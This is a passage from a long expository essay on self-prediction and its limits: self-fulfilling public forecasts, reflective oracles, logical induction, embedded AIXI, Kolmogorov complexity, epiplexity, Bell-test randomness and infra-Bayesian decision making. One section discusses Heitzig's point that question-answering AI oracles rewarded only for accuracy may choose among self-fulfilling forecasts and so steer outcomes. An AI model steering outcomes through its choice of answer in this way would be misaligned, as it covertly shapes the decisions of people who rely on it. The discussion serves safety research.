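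Gödel's theorem doesn't fill the gap either. Ganguly argues that a system that can't prove its own consistency may also be unable to prove that its prediction errors stay small. But such a system can still prove many general statements, such as that adding two to any even number gives an even number, so Ganguly would have to show that statements about prediction errors are among those it can't prove.

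The halting problem does imply a related claim, that no method can determine for every environment whether an agent's predictions will eventually fail. Suppose an environment contains a computer running some program, and the agent's errors stay small while the program runs but start doubling if it halts. A method that could determine whether the predictions will eventually fail could then determine whether any program halts, which is impossible. This argument requires environments in which the errors may never grow, and Ganguly's condition that λ is positive excludes them.

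Ganguly suggests that limits of this kind may help explain why language models drift off course in long chains of reasoning, but calls the idea "illustrative rather than empirical". The proof is incomplete, so it gives us little reason to accept this explanation.

### Does the lamp look uncaused?

If Emmy knows about the wiring, the contrary lamp is neither a miracle nor magic to her. A miracle in Shminux's sense has no observable cause, whereas the lamp's behaviour is obviously caused by her finger on the button. "The lamp does the opposite of what I announce" is a short and reliable rule, which she can use to light the room by announcing "off". She can also explain the rule by tracing the wire.

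The lamp would look much stranger if she didn't know about the wire and left her own announcements out of her model, as Alexei can safely do with his video game. Suppose she predicts each day that the lamp will stay as it was the day before. It then alternates between on and off. After a week she notices the pattern and predicts that it will continue, and the lamp stops changing. Once she gets used to this and predicts no change, it alternates again.

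These changes in the lamp's record all follow from changes in Emmy's own method of forecasting. A friend who knew how she revised her forecasts could write out the entire record in advance, so the record has a short description, unlike a run of coin flips. The changes seem to have no cause when Emmy looks only at the record, because her forecasting method is the one part of the world that she left out.

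Even if Emmy knows about the wire and checks the battery, the bulb and the circuit in advance, she can't look up which button she will press while she is still deciding. Any calculation that settled the matter would be part of making the decision. In those few minutes before noon, the state of the world already determines what the lamp will do, but Emmy's knowledge doesn't. Once she has pressed the button, she can fully explain why the lamp is on, which she could never do for a miracle like the second moon.

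## When can self-reference be given a consistent answer?

Emmy can't announce the state of her lamp correctly, because the lamp always does the opposite. Most things that respond to a forecast don't reverse it so completely. Suppose a radio station announces each morning what share of a town will go to the beach. People dislike crowds, so a high forecast keeps some of them at home. If the station announces a share p, the share that goes is

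R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

When the station announces 70%, only 42% go, and when it announces 20%, 62% go. But when it announces 50%, half the town goes, because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Mathematicians call a forecast like this a fixed point, because it is still true after people react to it.

### Public forecasts

Two papers from 1954 used fixed points to answer the claim that nobody can predict social events both publicly and correctly. The social scientist Herbert Simon wrote about election polls that influence the election. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered the price of a commodity when its suppliers have heard a forecast of that price.

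Both papers rely on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The case of a single forecast between 0 and 1 can be shown on a graph of the outcome R(p) against the forecast p, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The outcome also lies between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast is correct. Brouwer's theorem extends this to many forecasts at once, such as the prices of several goods.

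Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that Grunberg and Modigliani's argument needs only bounded quantities and a continuous response to the prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are the ones a forecaster would face even if the prediction were kept private.

That seems too optimistic, because the forecaster has to know the whole response curve to calculate the fixed point, including how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that real forecasters may never find this out.

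The radio station could use trial and error instead of the curve. If it announces 70% on the first day and then repeats each day's attendance as the next day's forecast, it will announce 42%, 53.2%, 48.7% and 50.5%. Each miss is 40% as large as the one before, so the forecasts soon settle at 50%. But suppose people respond more strongly, and the share that goes is 1.25 − 1.5p, limited to between 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% is still correct, but each miss is now 50% larger than the last until attendance reaches those limits. If the station starts at 60%, within a week the whole town will go to the beach one day and nobody will go the next.

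Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. The beachgoers are hermits, while customers in a bank run are trackers. In the model, people revise their expectations when these turn out to be wrong. A group with enough hermits then has a stable outcome, and forecasters who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could have been.

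Continuity is also a stronger condition than it looks. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A simpler problem is that people come in whole numbers. In a town of three, the beach formula gives 2.1 people for a forecast of none, 1.7 for a forecast of one, 1.3 for two and 0.9 for three. Rounded to the nearest person, that is two people for a forecast of none or one, and one person for a forecast of two or three, so every forecast is wrong. In a town of 1,001, the best forecast misses by only one person. But a town of one has the same problem as the contrary lamp, because the only resident goes to the beach if the station says nobody will and stays at home if it says somebody will.

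Being able to announce a percentage instead of pressing a button doesn't help Emmy much. Suppose the lamp comes on if she announces less than 50% and stays off otherwise. Then she should have said 100% whenever she announces less than 50%, and 0% whenever she announces 50% or more. No announcement is correct, because the graph of the lamp's response jumps over the diagonal, where the response would equal her announcement.

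The response has to involve chance as well. If the engineer builds a lamp that comes on with probability 1 − p when Emmy announces p, she can correctly announce 50%. Emmy could also keep the original panel and toss a fair coin to choose a button. A forecast of 50% written in her notebook beforehand would then be correct, because the lamp would be on about half the time, but whatever she announced with the buttons would still be wrong every day. Probabilities help her by replacing the question of whether the lamp will come on with the question of how likely it is to come on, which has a consistent answer.

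### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applied this idea to programs that predict each other. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins and consult the same oracle. For now, assume that M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1.

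The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can refer to itself by the same trick as a quine, so it can ask the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half. Suppose it returns 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

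If x were less than one half, the program would return 1 more than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer yes every time, which would make x equal to 1. If x were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make x equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be exactly one half. The oracle then answers yes half the time and the program returns 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

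The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If the program asks whether its probability of returning 1 is greater than 80%, the oracle has to answer yes 20% of the time, and the program returns 1 the other 80% of the time.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's probabilities as precisely as it likes, by asking whether each is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. But it can never confirm that a probability is exactly one half, since the oracle's random answer in that case looks like any other answer. Turing's contrary program defeated the perfect tester because the tester had to give a definite answer, whereas a reflective oracle can answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number it is asked about.

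To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's. They start with an infinite table that lists a provisional probability of "yes" for every question and a provisional probability of returning 1 for every program, and then revise every entry. If a question asks whether a program returns 1 with probability above p, its new entry is 100% if the program's current entry is above p, 0% if it is below p, and any probability if the two are equal. A program's new entry depends on its next step. If it is about to toss a fair coin, the new entry is the average of the current entries for the two programs it might become. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the table's probability of "yes".

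Because of the ties, each table has a set of permitted revisions. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities implies that some table is one of its own permitted revisions, and that table describes a reflective oracle. For the contrary program, the response has the same jump as Emmy's lamp, but the oracle may answer anything at exactly one half, which fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal.

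This proof doesn't show how to find the table. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), reflective oracles at first seemed as if they might lie beyond even the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. In 2016, however, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can print a series of guesses that gets as close as we like to each of the oracle's probabilities, but we can't tell when the guesses are close enough.

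The halting problem is limit-computable in the same way. You can guess that a program will run forever, and change your guess if it halts. You'll change it at most once, but while the program is running you can't know whether you'll have to.

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent could use the oracle to make decisions. Take Emmy's choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and suppose she values ten dollars at 1 and five dollars at 0.5. She writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

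(value of the ten − value of the five + 1) / 2 = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

She then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. It answers yes, so she takes the ten. If the two bills were worth the same, the probability would be one half and the oracle would answer at random, which wouldn't matter.

Emmy avoids dividing by zero only because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that she already has a program that works out what would happen if she took each bill. She couldn't calculate this before. They also assume that a program with access to the oracle can compute the laws of her world, and we have no reason to think that our world contains such an oracle.

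The method is more impressive when the world contains other agents. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, each player instead asks the oracle a single question, and the only consistent answers make both choose heads half the time.

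This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, even though each treats the others as ordinary parts of the environment.

### Sentences about their own price

A reflective oracle deals with the contrary program by answering at random. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary program that does something similar without coin flips or an oracle. The program is designed for logical uncertainty, such as when you have no time to calculate a very distant digit of π. It is then reasonable to give a probability of 10% that the digit is a 7.

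The program, called a logical inductor, works like a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the program's probability for the sentence, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The program adjusts its prices every day so that no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. "Fast" means computable in polynomial time, as in cryptography. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these prices have many of the properties we'd want from a good reasoner's probabilities.

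For each day n, there is a sentence that says, in effect, "On day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents that day, the sentence would be true and a share in it would pay a dollar, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the sentence would be false and the share worthless, so traders would sell.

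Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on the day approaches 80 cents as n grows. The proof requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. No trader can buy heavily just below 80 cents and sell heavily just above it, so each has some price at which they stop buying. Without this requirement, the market would face the same jump as Emmy when she announces a percentage to her lamp.

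Each of these sentences is true or false, depending on which side of 80 cents its price falls. The 80% probability makes sense only for the series. Over time, the share of true sentences keeps coming back to about 80%, and no fast method can find a lasting bias in the prices. Someone with far more computing power could calculate each price to enough decimal places to know whether the sentence was true, much as Emmy's friend can predict the lamp from a notebook.

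If Emmy were a logical inductor and the lamp came on whenever she announced less than 50%, she would learn to announce numbers extremely close to 50%, some slightly below it and others slightly above. The lamp would look to her like a coin toss, even though digits far after the decimal point in her own forecasts would determine whether it came on.

A logical inductor can usually tell what it believes. If you keep asking it whether the day's price of some sentence is between 60 and 70 cents, it learns to answer correctly and with almost complete certainty, unless the price is very close to 60 or 70. The sentences about their own price are difficult because their prices always end up very close to the boundary.

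These results are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues can't guarantee that a logical inductor will learn quickly, and they describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Agents that predict their own actions

Hutter's AIXI predicts only its percepts (observations and rewards) and takes its own actions as given. The obvious way to embed it in the world is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and look for programs that could have produced it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI and say that people had usually assumed, but not proved, that it would fail.

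None of the worlds AIXI considers can contain AIXI, so realizability fails when it must also predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about those actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Wyeth and Hutter then tested joint AIXI's predictions in about the simplest world possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the world sends the same digit back. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the world will repeat the agent's last digit. The probability joint AIXI gives to the whole record of percepts shrinks towards zero, even though a person would spot the pattern almost immediately.

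Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities removes this failure. Some of the programs it considers stop without printing another digit, so its probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to exactly 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic world that keeps running, even when an adversary chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

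The failure also depends on the adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such unhelpful actions itself. No computer could produce the sequence that makes it fail, but joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it might still produce that sequence.

Joint AIXI avoids Emmy's division by zero because it gives every finite history a probability greater than zero. But if it is almost certain to take the ten, its estimate of what happens when it takes the five depends on hypotheses in which it does something very unusual. Those hypotheses may be poor guides to what would happen.

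Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older variant of AIXI whose hypotheses also include programs with access to a reflective oracle. This "reflective AIXI" is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can include itself among them. They admit that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that predict their actions together with their percepts. Each hypothesis of such an agent describes a whole universe, including the agent. The paper focuses mainly on what happens when several learning agents have to predict each other.

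Much of the argument assumes that each agent has a "grain of truth", which is another name for realizability. This is hard to arrange for agents that learn about each other. Suppose agent 1's best strategy isn't on the list of strategies agent 2 considers possible. Adding it may change agent 2's best strategy to one that isn't on agent 1's list. Adding that one may change agent 1's best strategy, and so on. We need a list that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that list, which is another fixed point.

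For Cartesian agents, Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build such a list, which includes every computable strategy. They prove that suitable learners come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if the learners don't know the rules at first. Meulemans and colleagues report a different construction for embedded agents, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They say they have proved that it exists.

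Meulemans and colleagues report that agents end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if they have a grain of truth. Each agent's strategy is then nearly the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agents reach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them only under extra conditions.

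These agents can behave very differently from those of Fallenstein and colleagues. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse, even though both would do better if both cooperated. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, and so it may cooperate. Even when agents predict each other well, philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose an action because it is evidence of a good result that it doesn't cause.

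### More than one consistent answer

The beach forecast has only one fixed point, but other questions have several. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and want only to keep to the same side. They might both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin and crash half the time. All three are Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that each Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads to it. The drivers understand each other equally well in all three cases, but to avoid crashing they need to share an oracle that leads to one of the first two.

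When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one answer can be correct, and the forecaster may have to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks a forecaster how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the forecaster announces 0.1, the investors lose interest and 0.1 is correct. If it announces 0.9, they invest and 0.9 is correct. An answer of 0.8 is also correct, but unstable. All three answers are honest, and by picking one the forecaster helps decide what happens to the company.

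Rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't make the choice neutral. When a forecast p is correct, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.8. If the hopeful answer were 0.7 instead of 0.9, its average error would be 0.21, and an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would score best by predicting failure. Heitzig raises this problem because some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions and have no goals of their own.

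*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses forecasters who repeatedly adjust their forecast to the response it would produce, as the radio station did. They can reach a fixed point without preferring one to another, but which one they reach depends on their first guess. In the startup example, a first guess of 0.5 would probably lead down to 0.1, and a first guess of 0.85 would lead up to 0.9. The founder's future therefore depends on an arbitrary first guess, even though the forecaster has no goal.

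Heitzig suggests that the oracle announce a set of probabilities instead. The founder might take any part of this set seriously and ignore the rest, so the set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and proposes that the oracle report it.

For simple questions, if the response is suitably well behaved, the answer is a range between what would happen if the oracle gave no answer and the fixed point that repeated adjustment would reach from there. If the startup would have a 30% chance without a forecast, the range would run from 10% to 30%.

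The founder would then never hear that 0.9 was possible. Heitzig also gives a version that includes every fixed point, but she would learn very little from a range of 0.1 to 0.9. In both versions the oracle has no choice about its answer, although whoever picks the version makes a choice that affects the founder. The oracle also needs to know how people would react to every answer it might give, which is even more than Grunberg and Modigliani required of their forecasters.

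No physical agent could use the more powerful constructions. A program can approach a reflective oracle's answers but can never determine how close it is, and a logical inductor could run on an ordinary computer, but far too inefficiently to be useful. The radio station's method needs only yesterday's attendance, but it fails when people respond too strongly. When there are several fixed points, the station's first guess may determine which one comes true.

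## Can the agent tell which kind of limit it has met?

Shminux hopes that our world contains neither miracles nor magic, but leaves the matter to observation. Suppose Emmy has a record of a million binary digits and can't predict the next one. The digits may come from coin flips, from a short program with a secret key, or from something that responds to her forecasts. She would need to tell these sources apart to settle Shminux's question by observation.

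If the digits follow a rule and she finds it, she can prove it. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) points out that she only has to write a short program, not necessarily the shortest, and run it until it prints the digits and stops. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* says that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but that ordinary compression software such as gzip gives useful upper limits on it. With such software, biologists can compare two DNA sequences by checking how much space they save by compressing them together.

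Proving that there is no rule is much harder. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin ran into this problem in the early 1960s, on a programming course at Columbia University where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They realised that failing to find a shorter program didn't show that there wasn't one, but they couldn't even sketch a proof that a program was the shortest. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) explains why.

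### The Berry paradox

The explanation starts from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry, about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". Such a number must exist, because there are only finitely many phrases of ten words or fewer. But the quoted phrase has ten words and seems to define it.

"Definable" is vague, so Chaitin replaced English phrases with computer programs. He also replaced numbers that have no short definition with strings that we can prove have no short program. The proof must be in some formal system, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step. We assume that the system proves only true statements.

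Now write a program that goes through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops at the first one that shows some particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity of more than N bits, and prints that string. The program has to contain the number N, which takes about log₂ N bits, and the axioms and proof-checker, which take some fixed number of bits, c. Its total length is therefore about

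log₂ N + c.

Suppose c is 10,000 and N is a million. The program is then about 10,020 bits long. If it found a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. So there is no such proof, and the program searches forever. The same contradiction arises for every N from about 10,014 upwards, so this system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above that limit.

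This result is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the limit "surprisingly low"; it is often no more than a few thousand bits. We can prove by the counting bound that almost all strings of a million digits have a complexity close to a million, but we can't prove this for any particular string. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the example of a random string whose complexity is almost certainly above 100,000 bits, although nobody could prove this in ordinary arithmetic or set theory.

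Emmy can raise the limit by adding axioms. Chaitin shows that n bits of axioms can't be used to prove that a string has a complexity greater than n + c, but that a suitable set of axioms, about n bits long, would be enough to identify every string with a complexity below n. For example, an axiom might give the number of short programs that eventually halt, but Emmy would need some reason to believe it, and using it would be as impractical as it was with the book of lamps.

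On the question of miracles and magic, Emmy may therefore discover a rule behind an apparent miracle, but for a long enough record she can't prove that there is no rule to find. We don't usually demand proof in science, and after a century in which physicists have found nothing that predicts when an atom will decay, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone will. But Emmy should also expect a long run of failures if her digits came from a good pseudorandom function, which does follow a rule.

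Chaitin applied the same ideas to science, treating a scientist's observations as a string and a theory as a program that prints it. A theory as long as the observations is useless, and if there is no shorter one, the scientist can only present the data and say "it was this". The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that this allows too few kinds of description. The objection seems right, since physicists have a good theory of radioactive decay even though it leaves out which atoms decay. Chaitin himself said in *The Berry Paradox*, a 1993 lecture, that program length was the wrong measure of complexity for physics, biology and economics.

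### Structure and residue

Statisticians avoid this problem with a two-part description, which gives a model and then whatever the model doesn't determine. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description.

Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. Writing out the record in full takes 1,000 bits. If Emmy's model gives heads a probability of 70%, she can use a code in which likely results take less space than unlikely ones. Each head takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.5146 bits, and each tail takes log₂(1/0.3), or 1.7370 bits. (A code can use fractions of a bit if it encodes many flips together.) The whole record then takes

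700 × 0.5146 + 300 × 1.7370 ≈ 881 bits.

She also has to write down the bias, but only roughly, because 1,000 flips only reveal it to within a few percentage points. Choosing from 32 evenly spaced values is precise enough and takes 5 bits. The closest value to 70% is 22/32, or 68.75%, which makes the encoded record only about half a bit longer. Recording the exact number of heads would save that half a bit but take 10 bits instead of 5.

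The total is about 887 bits, plus a small fixed amount to specify the kind of model. By the counting bound, a fair coin would almost never allow such a large saving, so Emmy can be confident that the coin is biased.

The 5 bits for the bias are structure, because she can reuse them to predict how many heads will come up in the next 1,000 flips. The other 881 bits are residue, because they record which flips landed heads this time and don't help her predict the next flip.

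But this is only the residue left by one particular model. Suppose the coin landed heads seven times and then tails three times, and repeated this pattern 100 times. The biased-coin model would still need about 887 bits to encode the record, even though a very short program could print all of it. By Chaitin's theorem, if a residue is long enough, Emmy can never prove that it contains no further structure.

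### Epiplexity

How much structure an agent can find also depends on how much computing it can do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this into the two-part description. They consider only programs that run within some time limit, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data, X, using the program's probabilities. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the other term time-bounded entropy. For the biased coin, the epiplexity is 5 bits plus the fixed amount, and the time-bounded entropy is about 881 bits.

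Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit key into a million digits. An observer with unlimited time would find only 128 bits of randomness in them. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to fast programs finds almost as much time-bounded entropy as in real coin flips, and almost no epiplexity. This is sensible as a measure of what the observer can learn, but it means epiplexity can't help Emmy decide whether the digits came from coin flips or a secret key.

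*Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports a similar gap. Some physical states have negligible entropy for an unlimited observer, but a limited one can't compress them. The gap can close when the limited observer learns how the data were made. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a simulator of financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but the measured structure may fall sharply if the model also has the simulator's code.

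Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much they learned. In one experiment, language models received a row of 64 random cells and had to predict its state after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. The models learned Rule 15, which repeats itself, almost immediately, so it had little epiplexity. They made slow but steady progress on Rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, and its epiplexity was high. They made no progress on Rule 30, so the researchers recorded maximum entropy and no epiplexity.

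Yet 48 steps of Rule 30 on 64 cells take only 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. The rows looked random to these networks with this amount of training, but a different program of similar size could have predicted them perfectly. An estimate of epiplexity therefore depends on which programs the researchers try, as well as on the time limit.

Another experiment with Rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the steps in between. The direct networks did better on a small budget. As the budget grew, they seem to have learned more about the shapes that travel along the row and what happens when those shapes collide, and the epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule itself.

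So if Emmy's best model is a long list of special cases, she shouldn't conclude that the world has no simple rule. There may be one that she lacks the computing power to use. But Finzi and colleagues think such cases are unusual, and that with most natural data more computing reveals more structure. They found more epiplexity in text than in chess games or small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

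### Bell tests

Emmy can't prove that digits are random by looking at them, but she might learn more from how they were made. Physicists can test this with a game played by two boxes that can't communicate. In each round, each box gets a randomly chosen question, either 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, the boxes win if their answers differ. Otherwise, they win if their answers match.

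Suppose instructions fix each box's answer to each question. If the boxes win whenever at least one question is 0, the left box's answer to 0 must match both of the right box's answers, and its answer to 1 must match the right box's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the boxes lose when both questions are 1. Boxes with fixed answers can therefore win for at most three of the four pairs of questions.

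Physicists score the game by adding up, for the four pairs, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Boxes with fixed answers can score at most 3 − 1 = 2, a limit known as a Bell inequality. Sharing a secret key or a long list of prepared answers doesn't raise this limit. Quantum mechanics allows linked particles to score up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

In *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (2009), Pironio, Acín and colleagues played the game with two ytterbium atoms in separate vacuum chambers about a metre apart. They completed 3,016 rounds over about a month and scored 2.414, which corresponds to winning about 80% of the time. They calculated that boxes with prepared answers had less than a 0.08% chance of scoring so highly, even if they stored a record of earlier rounds. They certified from the score, with 99% confidence, that the results contained at least 42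 new random bits.

The number is small, but testing the digits alone could not have established it, because a pseudorandom generator can pass every standard test for patterns. Two such generators in separate boxes, however, can't score above 2 on the CHSH test.

The certificate depends on three assumptions: the atoms obey quantum theory, they do not influence each other during a round, and the questions are random and independent of the atoms. In this experiment, nothing actively prevented the atoms from influencing each other, although Pironio and colleagues had good reason to think that any interaction was negligible.

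*Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) points out that needing random questions to make random numbers seems contradictory. The experiment's 3,016 rounds used two random bits each, or 6,032 in total, to produce 42 new ones. Pironio and colleagues show that a longer experiment could produce more random bits than it uses by asking the same pair of questions most of the time. It would still need a small supply of trusted random bits to start.

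*Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) describes a stronger test with photons. The experimenters extracted 1,024 bits that were uniform to within one part in a trillion. They had to assume that no signal travels faster than light and that they could choose the measurements independently, but not that quantum theory is correct.

These results are still compatible with determinism if influences can pass between the two sides, as Pironio and colleagues say. Bohmian mechanics has such influences, because what one particle does can depend instantly on a distant measurement. People can't use these influences to send messages or predict the certified bits, for the same reason they can't predict a decay in a Bohmian world.

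The many-worlds interpretation keeps determinism in another way. Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, so there is no single result to predict. The laws determine how the whole set of branches develops. A few physicists instead reject the assumption about the questions and suggest that a common cause in the past fixes both the questions and the answers. This is hard to disprove, but it would require remarkable coordination between the atoms and whatever chooses the questions.

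Bell tests are therefore strong evidence for events without an *observable* cause, which is how Shminux describes miracles. Whether those events are "truly random" depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the interpretations predict the same results for these experiments.

### Sealed predictions

It is easier to find out whether something depends on Emmy's forecasts. In MIRI's example, someone maps the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The obvious test is to hide the map from the builders. If hidden maps turn out to be right and published ones wrong, the builders must be responding to the map.

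Emmy could test other forecasts in the same way. Each morning she writes one down and tosses a coin to decide whether to publish it or seal it in an envelope. Tossing a coin prevents a biased comparison, such as one where she publishes only the forecasts she feels sure of. For radioactive decays or a book of spells, sealing the forecast should not affect its accuracy. If a bank run happens only because people hear it is coming, sealed forecasts would be less accurate than published ones.

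Accuracy alone can mislead her, though. Suppose half the town goes to the beach when the radio station announces 50%, but 60% go when there is no announcement. A station that knows this can announce 50% on some days and seal a forecast of 60% on others, and be right every time. Its announcements still keep a tenth of the town at home. Emmy should also compare attendance on days with and without an announcement. Announcing several different figures at random and checking whether attendance changes with them would be an even better test, but she would have to publish some forecasts she knew were wrong.

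The seal also has to work. If a lamp responds to Emmy's memory, sealing her forecast in an envelope won't help, and somebody else will have to make the forecast without telling her. If sealed forecasts are just as bad as published ones, either the seal has leaked or her difficulty has another source, and she is back to wondering whether the thing is random or follows a rule she can't find.

### Acting without a model

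Emmy can often act sensibly without knowing which kind of limit she has met. She can use calibrated probabilities, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is enough for the doctor with the radioactive iodine. But Emmy can't expect to be right about individual cases, and she needs a record long enough to check her probabilities against. Something like the second moon would leave her with no such record.

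When Emmy can't explain a regularity, she can store a recipe and follow it. This takes memory, and she gets no warning when a change in conditions makes the recipe fail. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced the lemon juice that had protected its sailors from scurvy with juice from West Indian limes. The limes contained much less vitamin C, which nobody yet knew about. Scurvy returned on the Navy's Arctic expedition of 1875.

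Both methods rely on the future resembling the past in some way. If Emmy can't count on that, she can prepare for the worst. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random, with equal probability, will break even on average whatever the opponent does. But that player will only break even against someone who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every round.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends this kind of reasoning to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of such probability distributions, with no probabilities for which of them is correct. The agent works out how well each course of action would do under the worst distribution in the set, H, and chooses the action a for which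 that worst result is best:

max over a of (min over h in H of E_h[U(a)]).

E_h[U(a)] is the average value of taking action a if h is correct.

Suppose every second digit that Emmy sees is 0 and she finds no pattern in the others. An ordinary Bayesian would need a hypothesis about all the digits. Emmy can instead use the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0, which places no constraint on the others. Her hypothesis is true even if the other digits come from a secret key, a lawless sequence or an opponent who reads her forecasts. She still needs a form of realizability, since the true world has to fit one of her sets, but she doesn't have to describe that world in full.

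Choosing by the worst case can make Emmy too cautious. Suppose someone offers her a bet on one of the digits she can't predict. She wins ten dollars if it is 1 and loses one dollar if it is 0. In the worst case the digit is certain to be 0, so she turns the bet down. If those digits are really fair coin flips, she has given up an average gain of $4.50. If her set of possible worlds includes one where every action ends equally badly, the worst case is the same whatever she does, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer one action to another.

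## Why might an agent think its own mind is made of something else?

Emmy's model of the world has to include a model of herself, which is as incomplete as the rest and may be wrong about what she is made of. In *Matter, Mind and Models*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1965) tried to explain why people get so confused about how mental events relate to physical ones, and suggested how such a mistake could arise.

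### Minsky's divided self-model

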